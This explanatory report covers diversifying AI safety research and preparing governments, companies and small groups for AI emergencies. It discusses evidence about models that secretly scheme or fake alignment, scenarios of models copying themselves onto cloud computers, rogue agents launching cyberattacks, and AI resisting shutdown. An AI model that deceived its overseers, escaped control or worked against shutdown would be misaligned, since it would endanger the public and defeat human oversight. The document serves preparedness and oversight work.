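The failures of real projects are partly correlated. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of failing, including a 5% chance that they all fail because a shared assumption is false, and that their other causes of failure are independent. Going from one project to two cuts the chance of total failure from 10% to 5.3%, but adding eight more lowers it only to 5.0%. Adding just one project that doesn't need the assumption, instead of those eight, cuts the chance to 1.6%, even if that project fails 30% of the time. A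 funder who ranks projects only by their individual chances of success would choose any of the eight over it.

Shared assumptions distort evidence in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand and each paper, if its assumptions hold, is twice as likely to be reassuring about a safe model as about a scheming one. If the papers are independent and their assumptions all hold, they lower the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a mistake that would make them reassuring about any model, the chance of scheming is about 9%. If each paper instead had a separate 10% chance of such a mistake, the chance of scheming would be only 0.25%.

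Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques by judging each against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to be aligned during training. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong supervision were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, shared only one clear weakness with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal signals. Either could fail if a model drew dangerous lessons from its alignment training. These are two people's judgments about a sample of techniques, and nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model. A funder can still use the method by writing beside each project the assumption that would make it worthless if false, then counting the distinct assumptions instead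 of the projects.

AI agents that do research may make this problem worse, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for making models less eager to please used one approach from the existing literature. Wen and colleagues got more varied work and better scores by assigning each agent a different direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from variety, but they measured only how well a method did on the chosen tests, and variety is most valuable when those tests are wrong. A research director who wants protection against wrong tests will have to fund varied work even when it does not improve the score.

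## Readiness for AI emergencies in governments and companies

Safety research is of little use in an emergency unless somebody has the authority, staff and contacts to apply it quickly. Mengesha and colleagues show how much a government can plan for an emergency without knowing whether or when it will happen. In their example, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider. Somebody has to detect the copy, and one agency has to take charge. That agency needs the legal power to make the provider cut off the computers, technical staff who can judge how dangerous the model is, and people it can reach at night at both the developer and the provider.

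All of this has to work within hours or days, so most of it has to be in place beforehand. For instance, a cloud provider's lawyers will want to know which law applies before the company cuts off a paying customer.

### A simulated crisis

In 2025 the research organization RAND ran four two-hour exercises about a much worse version of this emergency. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

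The best response depended on who had attacked. Participants thought an attack by China would be an act of war, requiring the United States to respond assertively and guard against further moves around Taiwan. An attack by rogue AI agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government would struggle to do both at once, so participants wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

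In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk without shutting down everything. They did not know which systems those were, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Such a shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Participants also wanted a communication channel to China set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications networks that officials would use to organize a response.

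A list of capabilities officials wish they had is weak evidence of what would work. The second half of the scenario also starts after the agents have spread, by which point many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND planned further exercises in which participants would have some of the capabilities they had asked for. These should better show which capabilities matter.

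### Planning without ranking the risks

Governments usually estimate how likely and how harmful each possible emergency is, rank them in a risk register, and prepare for those at the top. This works poorly for AI because nobody has reliable probabilities. The assessment behind Britain's register also leaves out emerging risks judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, so a low guess can remove a threat from planning.

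In capability-based planning, a government considers a wide range of scenarios and identifies what it would need to be able to do in each. It then prioritizes capabilities that are useful in many scenarios or that protect cheaply against the worst ones.

Suppose there are ten possible crises. One has a 19% chance of being the next to happen, and the other nine have a 9% chance each. A capability that works only in the most likely crisis has a 19% chance of being useful next time. One that works in five of the others has a 45% chance. A government that prepares for the top-ranked risk will buy the first capability, although the second is more than twice as likely to be needed. The government could avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities of the crises in which each capability works. Capability-based planning gives the same answer without probabilities, by counting those crises.

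Counting scenarios equally in effect treats them as equally likely, so whoever writes the scenarios has a large influence on the result. In the 2000s, the US emergency agency FEMA drew up a list of capabilities from 15 national scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list was skewed toward it.

### The pilot study of August 2026

To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues used a fixed procedure to choose their scenarios. They described each of four kinds of crisis with three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers, preferring the more severe if several fitted. This produced just under 30 scenarios in total.

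They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its deployment. For each scenario, a capability had to pass through three "gates":

1. Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared it specifically?
3. Necessary: would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

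The second gate compares build time with the response window. Raters went through each scenario step by step and asked whether the government could get the capability working before delay made it less effective or more harmful. They then scored effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most:

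| Decision rule | What the government looks for |
|---|---|
| No regret | Capabilities that help without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Capabilities that help and cost only money and effort |
| No substitute | Capabilities that help and that nothing else can replace |
| Worst case | The same, counting only scenarios that threaten human survival |

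Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilizing institutions and joint international action at or near the top, so a government could start on these before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was the "decisive only" rule. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis by itself, and mobilizing institutions passed this rule in only 4% of scenarios. The ability to cut off an AI system's deployment passed in 32%, the most of any capability.

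The share of needed capabilities that a government could not improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. (If the percentages are of all the ratings, including cases where the scenario did not call for the capability, the shares of needed capabilities are even higher.)

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with some of the set "may effectively hold nothing". This seems too strong, because their rule counts a capability as indispensable even if it would be only partly effective, and an incomplete response can still limit the damage. In July, Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems before OpenAI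 knew that its agents were responsible. But the result is a good reason to rehearse the whole response together, since a government that tests each part separately may not notice that one is missing.

The numbers are very provisional because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would require many more experts, since there would be 1,820 combinations, each with up to five ratings. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would have to check separately what it can do. It does not cover when to start building a capability.

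The scenarios also lean toward fast progress in AI. The team compared them with five possible worlds that the British government described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but only about 14% fitted "Slow Burn". Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could reasonably give most of the scenarios less weight.

### Plans in Britain, the United States and China

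Britain already has a suitable process in its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities. For the first time, a separate team tried to find flaws in the results. However, the assessment was not specific to AI, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities government departments need.

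They recommend two inexpensive first steps. The government should name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check its existing relationships with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite a study by the research institute Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, but would have done better to have them beforehand.

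The United States has state reporting rules, but what counts as an emergency is less settled. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on signs to watch for. They also recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who report dangers.

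Reporting is the part that has moved fastest:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Published July 2025 |
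| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | Published July 2025 |

A reporting deadline doesn't help while the developer is unaware of the incident, and OpenAI took about a week after the July break-in to connect it with its own tests. Whoever receives the report must also be able to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting laws rely on such a recipient but don't describe what it should be able to do.

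China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something the country must monitor and prevent. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

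Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt if-then commitments. They also suggest direct channels between developers and the authorities, regular simulations of past incidents and near misses, and having computing providers monitor for AI systems that copy themselves. They focus mostly on prevention.

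Chinese regulators had some practice in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The authorities soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. This shows they can act quickly, but telling state bodies to stop using a program is much easier than stopping an AI system running in several countries.

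The fullest international comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an organization based in Beijing. It assessed public evidence on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and counted how many had "relatively stable" arrangements of various kinds:

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring signs of risk | About two thirds |
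| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Many of these countries could therefore notice a problem without having a settled way to respond. The assessment may miss secret plans and overrate published plans that nobody has tried. Joint exercises would help show which of those untried plans do not work, but they are among the least common arrangements.

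### Automatic shutdowns and authorized escalation

Once officials know about an incident, they have to decide how drastically to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control.

In an accidental emergency, many AI systems might, for instance, interact too fast for people to intervene and use up energy or money, though none of them is trying to escape. The remedy is a circuit-breaker that acts automatically and resets quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. In an adversarial emergency, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials then need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems to, in the most extreme case, shutting off power. They would have to keep the measures in place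 until they had confirmed that the threat was gone, because otherwise the emergency could start again.

Gruetzemacher thinks that governments and companies can install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, while escalation requires them to decide who may authorize which actions. The distinction is useful for planning but may be hard to apply on the first day because it depends on knowing the cause. The RAND participants had to wait a week to learn even who was behind the attack. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. Until officials know which case they face, the safest choice is probably a measure that suits both, such as isolating the affected systems.

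He also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. This would make officials more willing to act. In the earlier example of responses to an alarm, a shutdown was worthwhile only if the threat was at least 40% likely to be real. If backup systems halved the harm from a shutdown, that threshold would fall to 20%, and officials might be able to act a day or two sooner. Backups would also be useful in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, even if an AI emergency never happened.

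*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organization Apollo Research, considers what should happen if society becomes permanently vulnerable to losing control of AI. Its plan combines emergency response with threat modeling, deployment rules, testing and monitoring, all of which would have to continue indefinitely. A government could let these measures lapse after a few quiet years, just as it could let a stockpile of masks run down.

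### What companies are rehearsing

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios but that it does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

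According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This will do little for the immediate response, such as restoring a city's water supply, but it could still matter a great deal because legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is ready. Governments and independent groups therefore have good reason to prepare their own drafts.

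A proposal with bipartisan support in Congress would require a kill switch on advanced AI. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, and people have already downloaded many models that can cause harm. A switch could still be useful for models that run only on their developer's computers, if the developer tests it and someone has the authority to use it.

### Small groups outside government

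A small group can prepare to respond without waiting for a government. Forecasters at Sentinel, a small nonprofit, publish a weekly brief on signs of global catastrophe. Under Sentinel's early plans, they would alert a separate emergency team when they judged a risk high enough, then keep sending it forecasts.

The *Sentinel funding memo* describes a forecasting team of four people and an emergency reserve of ten. Once activated, the reserve would look for the most useful thing it could do. It might warn people in a position to act, gather information, or set up websites and defenses against cyberattacks. It could also carry out emergency plans written by other organizations, such as ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

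The main advantage of such a group is speed. It needs nobody's permission to publish a warning or call an official, and it can say publicly that a danger is serious while an agency is still checking the wording of its own statement. But it cannot inspect an AI company's internal records or make a cloud provider cut off a customer. It will be most useful if officials and companies already know and trust it, which takes years of good forecasts.

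Sentinel's forecasters practice every week, but a reserve may go years without being activated. The group's website still lists an emergency response lead as a possible hire. Without a leader and regular drills, a reserve of ten is closer to a list of volunteers than to a trained team. Paying one person to organize exercises would be a cheap improvement.

### The danger of emergency powers

A government that can cut off networks, seize computing power and shut down companies' systems could use the same powers against its opponents. In two of the RAND exercises, participants raised concerns about civil rights and security when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products. Hackers could also target these switches. Governments have often used the fear of public panic to justify authoritarian measures in disasters, and they could do the same in an AI emergency.

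One reply is that much of the preparation needs no new powers, because a government can name a lead agency, collect contacts and run exercises under existing law. In the pilot, coordination stayed near the top of the ranking even under the "do no harm" rule. This is a good argument for starting with coordination, but it does not address containment, which was the most decisive capability in the pilot and is also easy to abuse.

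Another reply is that unprepared officials may do more damage than prepared ones. Participants in the RAND exercises had no good way to attack the rogue agents, and they considered options ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. If officials had a tested way to shut down particular systems, they would have less reason to consider extreme measures. The law can also limit a narrow power more easily than a vague one. It could specify what evidence officials need, end each shutdown after a few days unless the legislature renews it, and require a public account afterward. Those limits would restrain a government that generally obeys the law but do much less to stop one that does not.

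The problem is hardest when the government itself is the threat. Some of the pilot's scenarios for concentration of power involve people authorized to use the AI system, and a lead agency that answers to those people would be of little help. Courts, legislatures and state governments therefore need some of their own technical staff and sources of information. Independent groups can also help by warning of threats that officials would prefer to keep quiet.
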